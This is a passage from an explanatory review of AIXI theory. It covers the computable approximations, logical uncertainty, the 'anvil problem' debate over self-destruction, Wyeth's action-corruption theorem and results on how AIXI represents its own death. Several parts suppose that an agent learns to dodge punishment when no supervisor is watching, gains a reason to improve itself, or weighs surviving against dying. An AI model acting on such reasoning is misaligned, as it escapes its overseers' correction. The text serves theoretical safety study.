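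None of these results gives a rate of convergence, and no program can compute one for a quantity that is limit computable but not computable. If a program could calculate when the estimates would be accurate enough, running the approximation until then would give the answer, and the quantity would be computable. This applies to Solomonoff's predictions. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, called the convergence of AIXI's trial outputs extremely slow and of no direct practical use. The positive theorem therefore shows that an ordinary computer can approach the target, but does not guarantee that a century of computing would get closer to it than a minute would.

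### AIXItl

Hutter first responded by looking for the best agent within fixed limits. He reported that cutting off every program in the mixture after a certain time works for passive prediction but fails for AIXI. His alternative, AIXI*tl*, considers policies that are at most $l$ bits long and compute for at most time $t$ per step.

Each candidate policy outputs an action together with a rating, which is its claim about how much reward it will earn. A policy could win by claiming an absurdly high number, so AIXI*tl* admits only policies with a proof that they never overrate themselves. It works as follows:

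1. Write out every string of a chosen length $l_P$ and keep those that are valid proofs that some policy's ratings never exceed its true expected reward under $\xi$.
2. Discard the policies that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, run every remaining policy for at most time $t$, and give a rating of zero to any that hasn't finished.
4. Take the action of the policy with the highest rating, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

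The proof search happens once and takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. After that, each step takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits, which is about thirteen characters of text, and $t$ is one second, a single computer would need roughly $4 \times 10^{22}$ years per action.

Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* always has at least as high a rating as any policy that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof. He also proved that its behavior converges to AIXI's as the limits grow. He concluded that if a computable solution to some AI problem exists, this algorithm is, roughly speaking, such a solution.

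The theorem doesn't fully support this conclusion. An excellent policy that can't estimate its own future reward will lose to a mediocre one that can, and so will an excellent policy whose estimates are honest but can't be shown to be honest by a short proof. Hutter listed both limitations himself. He hoped that heuristic search or better theorem provers might reduce the computation required, but expected that removing the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality would be very difficult.

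### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) gave up universality and produced an agent that ran on an ordinary computer, described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. They treated AIXI as a standard of optimal behavior to design towards, and replaced its planning and learning with methods that need less computation.

Exact planning has to consider every combination of actions and percepts up to the horizon. In the version of Pacman used in "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation", the agent had four actions, received 24 bits per step and looked eight steps ahead, which makes up to $2^{208}$ combinations, or about $4 \times 10^{62}$. The agent instead sampled possible futures from its current model, recorded the average reward that followed each action, and devoted more of its later samples to the promising actions. Within each simulated future, it updated its beliefs after each simulated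 percept, so its plans could still take into account the value of gathering information.

For learning, Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees. Each tree predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and smaller trees get more weight. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from 1995, can average over a huge number of these trees with little computation. In Pacman, the trees used at most the last 64 bits. Each step took 26 bits, including the action, so the model's memory covered about two and a half steps. Veness and colleagues proved that their kind of mixture predicts well if it contains a good model of the environment, but a world with longer-lasting hidden causes may have no good model in this class.

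*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) reports the agent's results on several small test problems, including two mazes and a simplified poker game. The agent converged to the best possible score on every problem where that score was known. In the poker game, it learned to play nearly the best response to an opponent with an equilibrium strategy, without knowing the rules. This took about five million steps of experience, with 3,000 simulated futures and 1.5 seconds of search per move. At Pacman, it learned several important concepts but played imperfectly.

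The scores show that a single program combining Bayesian learning with sampled planning could learn quite different games from scratch. They are weak evidence about AIXI, since the program doesn't use the Solomonoff prior. Both algorithms that made the program feasible came from outside AIXI theory. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still describe practical algorithms that scale as elusive, and acknowledge that AIXI theory is not the main driver of modern AI.

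### Networks trained to imitate universal prediction

In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff induction, the learning part of AIXI, by training neural networks to predict sequences produced by randomly generated programs.

The idea relies on the usual training objective, under which a network that gives probability $q$ to the symbol that actually comes next incurs a loss of $-\log q$. The average loss is lowest when the network gives each symbol its true probability under the source of the data. If the source is a universal machine running programs written by coin tosses, the true probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$. A perfectly trained network would therefore make Solomonoff's predictions without running any of the candidate programs when it predicts, because that computation was done during training.

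Genewein and colleagues conclude that this recipe could in principle reach the universal limit. The result assumes a large enough network and training that finds the optimum, and it doesn't show how close a real network gets. Whoever generates the data also has to stop programs that run too long, so in practice the network learns to imitate a time-limited version of $M$. Hutter had warned that such versions suit prediction better than action.

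Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to large language models. They see training a huge predictor on internet text as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, and they think adding explicit planning would bring it closer to AIXI's design. They call the argument incomplete and inconclusive, and note that today's models remain weak at continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

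### A universal agent that doesn't model the world

AIXI and the other established universal agents are model-based, meaning they predict what the environment will do and then plan. Much of practical reinforcement learning is model-free and directly estimates how much reward an action will lead to. Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (February 2026) introduced AIQI, the first model-free agent proven to behave near-optimally in this general setting.

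AIQI applies universal induction to returns, which are totals of discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded to a fixed number of levels. It learns to predict returns from past examples, but the most recent ones are incomplete. If $H$ is 10, the return from step 95 includes rewards up to step 104, so it can't be computed at step 100. AIQI therefore inserts returns into its history only at intervals of at least $H$ steps. With an interval of 10, it predicts the return from step 100 using a history that contains the returns from steps 90, 80, 70 and so on. A separate predictor handles each position in the 10-step cycle. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random.

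Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI's shortfall from the best achievable value eventually stays below any chosen $\varepsilon$. This guarantee is stricter than the weak asymptotic optimality of BayesExp. AIXI can't meet it, because Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can when $\varepsilon$ is below a quarter.

The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent must give the truth a probability above zero. Here the truth includes the returns from AIQI's own behavior, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that is at best limit computable. AIQI therefore does without AIXI's planning but still relies on uncomputable induction.

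AIQI also shares Thompson sampling's problem with irreversible mistakes. If $\tau$ is 0.01, it will choose "right" at random about once in 200 steps. In environment H, where a single "right" is ruinous, it is therefore certain to ruin itself eventually, yet it still counts as near-optimal under the theorem.

### What unlimited computation removes from view

Approximations address the amount of computation AIXI requires. But the model leaves out some problems that real agents face, because an agent with unlimited computation doesn't have them.

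One is what researchers call logical uncertainty, an agent's uncertainty about the results of its own calculations. Suppose that "left" gives a reward of 0.5 as before, and that "right" gives a reward of 1 at every step if a certain far-off digit of π is 0 or 1, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows this rule. AIXI has nothing left to learn, since it has already run the program that computes the digit. An agent with an ordinary computer knows the definition of π but still doesn't know the digit. It could sensibly give "right" a 20% chance of producing a reward, but standard probability theory doesn't justify this, because it requires the agent to assign a probability of 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows.

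The agent also has to choose what to compute. Over $m$ steps, trying "right" once and then adapting is worth $0.6m - 0.4$, as in the original two-hypothesis example. The agent could instead keep going left while it calculates the digit, and then act on the answer. If the calculation takes $k$ steps, this is worth

$$0.5k + 0.6(m-k) = 0.6m - 0.1k.$$

Calculating is better than trying if it takes fewer than four steps, and worse if it takes more. Real agents constantly face choices like this, usually without knowing how many steps the calculation will take. AIXI never does, because its environment does not change while it computes.

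The model leaves out self-improvement for the same reason. Faster hardware or a better algorithm would be useless to AIXI, and its equation assumes that AIXI will also choose every future action. The bounded version, AIXI*tl*, has much the same limitation because it selects among policies but can't rewrite the procedure that selects them.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has objected that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic model of bounded reasoning because it leaves out logical uncertainty. Cole Wyeth, an AIXI researcher and a co-author of the Google DeepMind report, thinks this is probably true but not necessarily a criticism. In his view, practical approximations have to cope with limited computation, while AIXI is the limit point they approach. He doubts that how an early superintelligence copes with its limits will matter much for understanding it, except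 perhaps for systems that build their own successors. He also accepts that the original model doesn't help explain self-improvement.

Wyeth's reply works for questions whose answers change gradually as computing power grows. More computation should generally improve an agent's predictions, and it is useful to know what the best possible predictions are. The reply is weaker for questions that disappear when computing power is unlimited. An agent that already knows every digit of π gains nothing by calculating one before acting, so we can't learn from it how a bounded agent should decide whether to do the calculation.

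Making the mixture computable wouldn't bring these questions back. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior makes it computable by giving less weight to slow programs. Genewein and colleagues call the resulting agents impractical, but even if somebody could build one, it would evaluate its smaller sum exactly and have no uncertainty about the result.

AIXI's uncomputability in itself did little harm, because nobody mistook AIXI for a program that could run. Hutter's claim to have reduced artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions" was more misleading. It suggests that the remaining problem was efficiency, when part of it was the conceptual problem of what an agent should believe about calculations it hasn't finished.

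## The anvil problem

Other objects can break a real computer, but not the private tape that Cartesian separation gives AIXI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a well-known objection to AIXI on this difference. When someone remarked that enough computing time would let us build a working AI from AIXI*tl*, the bounded version, Yudkowsky replied in a blog comment that both AIXI and AIXI*tl* would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Anvil Problem* still presents the objection in his words.

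Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, developed the remark into a full argument in a series of posts about Solomonoff induction. He thinks that even if AIXI were computable, it would be a bad model for a machine that is part of the physical world. His most detailed post on AIXI, *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), is a dialogue between himself and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

### The argument

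Bensinger names the model's two machines Alice (the agent) and Everett (the environment). Everett can only send Alice bits, but a real environment could also damage her memory or crush her. People can easily imagine a pill that would erase their memories, but Alice cannot form the equivalent hypothesis about herself.

Bensinger contrasts Alice with TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976. Its programmers had represented falling as gravity moving a character from one place to another. When an ant fell into a river, the program inferred that gravity was in the river too, and that gravity drowned because it had no friends to rescue it. TALE-SPIN drew too few distinctions between kinds of things, whereas Alice separates her own thinking from everything else so sharply that she can't consider whether the same physical laws govern both.

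Applied to AIXI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes its own choices as the output of a breakable object.
2. Evidence can only shift probability between hypotheses that AIXI already has. Nothing it learns about its hardware can supply the missing one.
3. AIXI tries an untested action when it estimates that the possible gain outweighs the risk, and its estimate leaves out the risk that its own thinking will stop or go wrong.
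4. An AIXI that runs on physical hardware may therefore destroy that hardware as an experiment.

Xia challenges the second premise. Engineers could attach a scanner that reports the states of the machine's transistors as percepts, so AIXI would learn in detail how its body works. Bensinger answers that AIXI could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still assume that all its future actions will follow from correct reasoning about intact memories. The equation builds in this assumption because it has a $\max$ at every future step, regardless of what happens before that step.

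Bensinger admits that it is hard to say what AIXI would expect to see after the anvil fell. If AIXI had always been in a laboratory, it would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might think that smashing the camera would improve the view.

Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI would do this "at some point" is stronger than the premises allow. AIXI eventually stops exploring, so it may never try some actions. The claim fits AIQI better, because AIQI sometimes acts at random and would eventually release the anvil if a single action could do so.

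### What AIXI can and cannot represent

In a comment under his post, Bensinger wrote that AIXI "can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". An indexical hypothesis is about which part of the world the agent is.

AIXI's physical hypotheses already cover much of what would follow from its destruction. Suppose AIXI controls a robot with a camera and a reward receiver. Some program describes a world where, once the anvil has fallen on the robot, the image stays black, the reward stays at 0, and further actions have no effect. AIXI would still wrongly assume that it goes on choosing actions in that world, but those choices wouldn't change the expected reward, so the mistake doesn't distort its decision about the anvil.

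Environment H in the earlier example has the same structure if "right" means dropping the anvil. Dropping it achieves nothing in A, earns a reward in B, and leads to a reward of 0 forever in H. With the same odds between A and B as before, a probability of one sixth for H is enough to stop AIXI from ever dropping the anvil. The practical dispute is therefore about how much probability AIXI would assign to H before any anvil has fallen on it.

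Bensinger expects the answer to be very little. He argues that for any program that predicts an unprecedented blackout, a shorter one fits the same past and predicts that the pattern will continue. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* had the opposite intuition, that a program modeling physics in general already covers what anvils do to computers and would need extra code to exempt one computer. Another commenter replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight must single out that computer anyway, because the program has to explain the computer's inputs and outputs. Nobody in the exchange calculated the length of any of these programs.

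Bensinger also argues that AIXI can't learn from the fate of others. Bensinger can watch other people die or suffer brain damage and draw conclusions about a class of minds that includes his own. AIXI could watch an identical machine being crushed, but it would have no hypothesis that both machines' choices arise in the same way. Commenters proposed situations in which it might learn something similar anyway. One imagined a single AIXI running on linked machines in several cities. Each time it lost a machine, it would lose its ability to see and act in that city, and it could extrapolate to losing them all. Another suggested putting several copies of AIXI*tl* in a room and letting each read the others' percepts. The simplest explanation of all the percepts might treat a copy's own percepts like the rest, so if an anvil turned one copy's percepts to garbage, the other copies would have a reason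 to avoid anvils.

Damage that changes AIXI's choices is harder for it to represent. Suppose a magnet near the processor makes the robot act foolishly, while the camera and the reward receiver keep working. AIXI has no hypothesis that its own reasoning has gone wrong. It might still learn that magnets lead to foolish movements, but that depends on a detail of its definition that both sides overlooked for years.

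### Souls and pain

According to Cole Wyeth, who has discussed the problem with Hutter at length, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because people historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Wyeth also reported Hutter's view that AIXI could use its camera to watch itself act and build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its choices. Hutter compared this to writing on paper, when you see your hand holding the pen and can read what you have written.

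People who believe in souls still wear helmets and go to hospital, but they also feel pain, and people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. Children also depend on adults. One parent commented that without precautions and active monitoring, his children would long since have been maimed or killed by just this kind of mistake. The comparison shows that an agent can survive with a false theory of its own mind if something else warns it of danger.

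Xia proposes giving AIXI such warnings through its rewards. Hutter had suggested that a person could watch the agent and press a reward or punishment button. The person could lower the reward a little when AIXI began to lift the anvil, and raise it when AIXI moved away from a volcano. AIXI would learn to avoid these dangers without understanding death. Xia adds that Solomonoff induction is very good at generalizing, so after being warned about eight deadly things, AIXI should recognize a ninth.

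Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly. If a threat were exotic enough, AIXI might correctly predict that the programmers wouldn't notice it and wouldn't press the button. It would also see their hands move towards the button before each punishment, and could infer that it wouldn't be punished when nobody was around.

Bensinger also points out that small punishments don't deter an agent that suspects a large prize. Suppose AIXI gets 0.5 per step and has 10,000 steps left. It assigns a 1% chance that jumping off a cliff would raise its reward to 1 per step, and otherwise expects the jump to change nothing. The expected gain is $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 50$, so AIXI would accept any punishment below 50 points, the amount it normally earns in 100 steps. He concludes that the punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could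 still earn, and that avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI did.

Wyeth suggests that a robot body could automatically send pain signals to AIXI. No supervisor would have to be present, and nobody would have to explain to AIXI what its body is. But these signals help only with dangers that cause pain before they kill. Bensinger's example is a robot that rescues mountain climbers. Its designers can't simply teach it to stay away from cliffs, because it has to work near them, and one wrong step could destroy it without any useful warning.

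### The specialists' replies

Three AIXI researchers commented on drafts of the posts, and Bensinger published their remarks without naming them. One saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving a fixed observation, such as "black", with the worst possible reward. AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but this researcher suspected that no agent can, and thought an agent could avoid anvils without that understanding.

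The same researcher argued that AIXI can handle many changes to its own hardware. Suppose after step 718, choosing action $a_1$ has the effect that $a_2$ used to have, so the robot stretches out its right arm instead of its left. This defines another environment. If a program can describe the change, the new environment is already in AIXI's hypothesis class, and AIXI can learn it from what it sees. Other agents are no better off than AIXI when no program can describe the change.

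The researcher called AIXI's lack of guaranteed near-optimality "a blessing", since an agent that doesn't test everything is easier to keep away from danger. Adults could steer it with bad rewards and even deception, as they do with children, and it would explore less than a teenager. The researcher conceded that this might be very hard in practice over long periods.

A second specialist called the dialogue good philosophy but thought its arguments revealed no problem for AIXI up to human-level intelligence. The specialist argued that an embodied AIXI would observe parts of its body and develop an increasingly accurate model of itself, though never a perfect one. The specialist also complained that verbal arguments are seldom conclusive and asked for more formal work.

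### Irreversible mistakes

Some critics thought Bensinger had misidentified the difficulty. A new agent of any design has never seen an anvil crush anything and can't learn from its own destruction. On this view, the problem is learning in an environment where some mistakes are permanent, and every learner faces it. A commenter on one of Bensinger's earlier posts argued that it has no fully general solution, because the agent needs either a supervisor or prior knowledge of its particular environment.

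Yudkowsky's original comment mixed up the two problems. He wrote that AIXI's mathematics assumes an agent can always recover from its losses. Some of the optimality theorems assume this, but AIXI's definition doesn't. Its hypothesis class includes environments where losses can be permanent, such as HeavenHell and puzzles in which pushing a box into a corner makes the level unsolvable.

Bensinger accepted that even an agent with a realistic view of itself would need plenty of representative data, but he distinguished ignorance from bias. An agent may drop the anvil because it has never seen anything dangerous happen, or because it began with a prior that misrepresents its own situation. More data should correct the ignorance but may never correct the bias. He argued that AIXI was supposed to go wrong only for lack of data, so a bias in its prior counts against treating it as a universal standard.

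If ignorance is the whole problem, an AIXI that has watched anvils crush many other computers should become as careful as any other well-informed agent, but if Bensinger is right, it should remain somewhat reckless no matter how much evidence it sees. Testing which diagnosis is right requires a precise account of what AIXI learns when something interferes with its choices.

### Two versions of AIXI

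Wyeth gave such an account about a decade after Bensinger's posts. He and Hutter could not agree about the anvil until they discovered they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

Defining AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward determines its actions only for histories that it could produce itself. If it would always begin with "right", the definition doesn't specify what it does after a history that begins with "left". Such histories are called off-policy. They can arise when an electrode in the hardware makes the body do something other than what AIXI chose, which Wyeth calls action corruption.

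One version of AIXI takes the actions that actually happened as given and chooses the best continuation, as the equation does if we put the actual actions into it. Wyeth compares this agent to somebody who watches a friend play a video game badly and is then handed the controller. The friend's bad moves aren't evidence about the rules of the game. Likewise, AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts from actions but don't predict the actions themselves, so a corrupted action isn't evidence for or against any of them. This version therefore can't infer from the electrode that an anvil might permanently corrupt its actions.

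The other version ignores the actual actions and recalculates what it would have chosen. If $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and $e_i$ is the percept at step $i$, the recalculated choices are

$$a^*_k = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{k-1} e_{k-1}).$$

The agent works out $a^*_1$, combines it with the first percept to work out $a^*_2$, and repeats this up to the present step. It then acts as if it had taken these actions. An anytime algorithm can still approximate this version, but at step $t$ it takes about $t$ times as long to converge.

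The two versions can behave very differently. Suppose AIXI has learned that "left" gives a reward of 0.5 and "right" gives 1, and somebody installs an electrode that swaps the two actions. AIXI chooses "right", the body goes left, and the reward is 0.5. The first version's record shows "left, 0.5", which matches what it expected of "left". It therefore keeps choosing "right" and getting 0.5, for a total reward of 50 over 100 steps.

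The second version works out that it chose "right" and got 0.5, so something must have changed. It now expects no more than 0.5 from "right", and "left" has always given a reward of 0.5, so it expects to lose nothing by trying "left". The electrode turns this into "right" and the reward is 1. If it continues to choose "left", it collects 99.5 over the same 100 steps.

### The theorem on corrupted actions

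Wyeth proved a general result about the second version. Let $f$ be a rule that gives the probability of each actual action, given the chosen action and the history so far. There are two ways to set up the interaction:

- The recalculating agent, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, acts in an environment $\mu$, and $f$ corrupts its choices before they reach $\mu$.
- Ordinary AIXI acts without any corruption in a larger environment $\mu_f$, which applies $f$ to each incoming action and then responds as $\mu$ would.

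The theorem is that every sequence of percepts has the same probability in both cases. The expected rewards are therefore equal too:

$$V_\mu^{f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi}$$

The proof is that the recalculated choices go into $f$, and the output of $f$ goes into $\mu$, whether $f$ belongs to the agent's hardware or to the outside world. The probability of any percept sequence is therefore a sum of the same products in both cases.

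If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is too, so AIXI gives it a positive prior probability and can learn it. The agent only has to learn that something between its choices and its movements can go wrong, which is an ordinary fact about an environment. It never has to represent its choices as the output of a physical object. Wyeth adds that if the percepts include an image of the body's movements, as in a mirror, the agent can see when the body has done something else.

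The theorem also clarifies when the specialist's argument about the swapped arms holds. The argument assumed that AIXI would remember choosing $a_1$, so it is correct for the version that recalculates its choices but fails for the version that reads the actual actions from the record.

Wyeth interprets this to mean that the recalculating version handles computable action corruption optimally, but that is true only in the sense that AIXI itself is optimal. The theorem equates the two agents' results without showing that either does well, and a version of it holds for any deterministic policy, including bad ones. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI might do badly in $\mu_f$, and the recalculating agent would then do equally badly in $\mu$.

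### Harmless tampering

To apply the theorem to the anvil problem, Wyeth describes a training period before AIXI is given powerful limbs. Engineers show it data about the outside world and tamper with its hardware in ways that do no lasting damage. Bensinger's Xia had similarly proposed that the engineers hold a magnet to a fuse and let AIXI see its right arm slow down.

The tampering obeys the laws of physics, so as AIXI learns physics, it needs few extra bits to describe how magnets and electrodes change its actions. It therefore gives more weight to environments that combine ordinary physics with this kind of corruption, where crushing the processor carries a serious risk of permanent interference, possibly with a reward of 0 forever. In the earlier example, the training raises the probability of H without anybody dropping an anvil, and when that probability is high enough, AIXI leaves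 the anvil alone.

One objection is that AIXI might conclude that its choices never have any effect, since physics determines what the processor does even when nobody tampers with it. Wyeth thinks this is unlikely because predicting the processor's behavior from physics would be very difficult, especially since a machine that really runs AIXI is too complex for any of AIXI's hypotheses to contain. The recalculated choices predict the body's movements perfectly whenever nobody interferes, so hypotheses in which the choices matter make better predictions in those periods. During the tampering, hypotheses that include corruption do better.

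This part of the argument is informal, and Wyeth lists several gaps in it. It applies only if somebody has built a very good approximation of AIXI. Such a machine would sometimes choose worse actions than AIXI. With more computing power, it might classify its earlier mistakes as corruption and conclude that more computing power prevents corruption. It would then have a reason to improve itself. Wyeth couldn't prove this, because the approximations may not converge smoothly. He also suspects that the agent can discover its physical nature only through interference, and that observing that computers exist might not be enough.

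The theorem also covers only corrupted actions. The recalculation starts from the percepts in memory and assumes they are accurate. Bensinger had pointed out in 2014 that training AIXI not to tamper with its memories won't achieve much if the tampering makes it forget the lesson.

### What the definition settled

The equation shows that no environment in AIXI's hypothesis class changes how AIXI chooses. People knew before AIXI existed that computers can break, but the formalism made it possible to state exactly which belief was missing. Critics and defenders largely agreed on that point.

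They disagreed about what AIXI would do, and nobody proved an answer. Wyeth has remarked that he never saw anyone argue the anvil problem very rigorously, and that being unable to assume AIXI would protect itself doesn't prove it would destroy itself. In 2025, he and Hutter were still trying to formalize the "commonly asserted failures" of AIXI as an embedded agent. Their paper, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mostly studies a variant that predicts its own actions together with its percepts, so its theorems don't settle whether the original AIXI would drop the anvil.

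The question as Yudkowsky and Bensinger posed it had no single answer. AIXI's response to an anvil depends on the reference machine, which sets the initial probability of ruin, and on the agent's experience before it meets the anvil. If its training included tampering, the response also depends on which of Wyeth's two versions is running. Both sides usually left all three unspecified but spoke as if the equation determined the outcome.

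The Cartesian separation misled people here, but the critics were partly at fault. They were right that AIXI has a false picture of itself, but they inferred too quickly that it would destroy itself as a result. For corrupted actions, Wyeth found a repair that keeps the separation and uses only algorithmic probability and decision theory. Nobody has shown that the same approach works for damaged memories.

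## How AIXI represents its own death

AIXI's mathematics includes something like a chance of dying, even though AIXI has no hypothesis in which something breaks the machinery that makes its choices. Some programs in its mixture print percepts for a while and then never print another. Their share of the probability is not assigned to any percept, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one.

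### Missing probability

A set of probabilities that may add up to less than one is a semimeasure. An ordinary probability measure always adds up to exactly one. Suppose that after AIXI's latest action, programs with 30% of the remaining weight print a reward of 1, programs with 50% print a reward of 0, and programs with 20% print nothing ever again. AIXI then gives the two possible percepts probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 is missing. In general, the probability missing from a semimeasure $\nu$ after history $h$ and action $a$ is

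$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)$$

where $e$ ranges over the possible percepts.

Hutter included these programs because no algorithm can filter them out, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains. He didn't include them to make AIXI mortal.

In their paper on bad priors, Leike and Hutter mentioned that the missing probability could be interpreted as the chance that the environment ends or the chance that the agent dies. In their paper on AIXI's computability, they called it a philosophical debate whether an environment could reasonably have a chance of ending, and declined to enter it.

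### Death as the end of percepts

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) adopts the second interpretation. It defines an agent as dying at step $t$ if the environment produces no percept at that step. A policy chooses each action from a history that ends with a percept, so without a new percept there is no next action. The probability of dying at a step is then the missing probability $L$. This definition can represent any sequence of death probabilities, since each corresponds to some semimeasure.

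"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" compares treating missing probability as the chance of death with a more familiar model, in which death is a state that the agent can enter but never leave. To convert the first model into the second, one keeps the probabilities of all ordinary percepts and assigns the missing probability to a special "death percept" that carries a reward of 0 and repeats forever. The probabilities now add up to one. Every policy has the same expected reward as before, because the new histories differ from the old ones only by a string of zeros. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore behaves identically in both environments.

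So environment H in the earlier example, where one "right" leads to a reward of 0 forever, is equivalent to an environment where one "right" ends the percepts. This equivalence lets AIXI plan around its death without any explicit concept of it, but also means that AIXI values being dead at exactly 0, although nobody chose that value and it isn't in AIXI's definition.

The proof uses the revised formula for expected reward from Leike and Hutter, since Hutter's original formula ignores histories that end early.

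### Shifting the rewards

Suppose an agent has 10 steps left and can either live at a reward of 0.5 per step or take an action that kills it immediately. Living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −0.5 per step, or −5 in total, while dying is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to die.

For an agent that can't die, the same change doesn't affect which option is best. If the agent can earn 0.5 or 0.2 per step for 10 steps, the options are worth 5 and 2 before the change and −5 and −8 after it, so the first is better either way. Leike and Hutter had noted that rescaling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged when the environment is an ordinary probability measure.

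Martin and colleagues proved the general result for AIμ, the version of AIXI that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action is worth more than 0, AIμ avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can change which action the agent prefers, even when no reward becomes negative. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the percepts end before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. Always choosing action 1 has value 1, and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, these values become 0 and 1/3, so the agent now prefers the dangerous action.

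Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c$, after discounting, for each step the agent expects to live, so it acts as a bonus for surviving, or a penalty if $c$ is negative. Martin and colleagues call this effect very unusual, since such changes normally don't affect behavior. It is easier to understand if we count death as an outcome, because the shift changes the value of every other outcome. In the 10-step example, also lowering the value of death by 10 would restore the original preference. Where zero is set doesn't matter for an immortal agent, which never has to compare living with not living, but it determines how much a mortal agent wants to survive. This is easy to overlook unless the model makes it explicit.

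Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety mechanism. Designers could give an agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Unlike other proposals for such "tripwires", this one doesn't require designers to specify a forbidden condition and enforce it against a clever agent, because stopping would serve the agent's own objective. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

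The theorem on suicide in "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" covers an agent that knows which actions end its percepts, but AIXI has to estimate this from its mixture of programs. If most of the weight is on programs that keep printing a black image and the lowest possible reward after the hardware is destroyed, AIXI has no reason to destroy it, even when all rewards are negative.

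### Learning that it will survive

AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying also changes with experience. Suppose it considers two hypotheses. Under the risky one, it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. The safe one makes the same predictions about what it will see if it survives, but the chance of death is zero. The risky hypothesis is true, and AIXI starts out 99% confident in it.

Each step AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. Its confidence in that hypothesis falls to about 34% after 50 steps and about 0.3% after 100. By then, AIXI estimates its chance of dying at the next step at less than one in 3,000, when the true chance is one in ten.

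Martin and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Every risky environment has a safe counterpart in which the percept probabilities are scaled up to add to one. While AIXI lives, its belief in the risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe counterpart, and it falls every time AIXI survives a real risk. Only AIXI's own death could count in favor of the risky environment, and AIXI can't learn from that. In the limit, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual course of action goes to zero, whatever the true chance is. The agent in the example has only about one chance in 38,000 of surviving 100 steps, so it will probably never come near the limit, but its confidence that it will survive starts to grow after the first step.

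Watching another machine get crushed wouldn't help AIXI decide between the two hypotheses, because both predict the same sights in the same proportions. This supports part of Bensinger's claim that AIXI can't learn from the fate of others, although such evidence might still shift weight among its other hypotheses.

The updating itself is correct, since survival is more likely in a safe world. If 99 out of 100 worlds were risky in this way, nearly all the agents still alive after 100 steps would be in safe worlds, and their confidence would be justified. But the rare survivor in a risky world would be badly wrong and have no way to find out.

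AIXI doesn't become less cautious about dangers it avoids. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with one safe action and another that is like jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so the hypothesis that jumping is fatal and the hypothesis that it is safe predict its experience equally well, and their relative weights stay the same. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". It becomes less cautious only about risks it takes and survives, which is a bad property for something like Bensinger's mountain-rescue robot, whose job is to work near cliffs.

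### Death or ignorance

These results depend on reading the missing probability as a chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the 2025 paper, Wyeth writes that he does not think this interpretation has been sufficiently justified. In the paper, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

The missing probability could differ from the robot's chance of being destroyed. A program that prints percepts for exactly 1,000 steps and then stops is only slightly longer than one that continues, because the number 1,000 takes few bits to write. It adds to the missing probability at step 1,001 even if nothing dangerous happens then. Conversely, a program that simulates ordinary physics might go on printing black images long after an anvil had crushed the robot. AIXI would then expect the robot's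 destruction without any missing probability.

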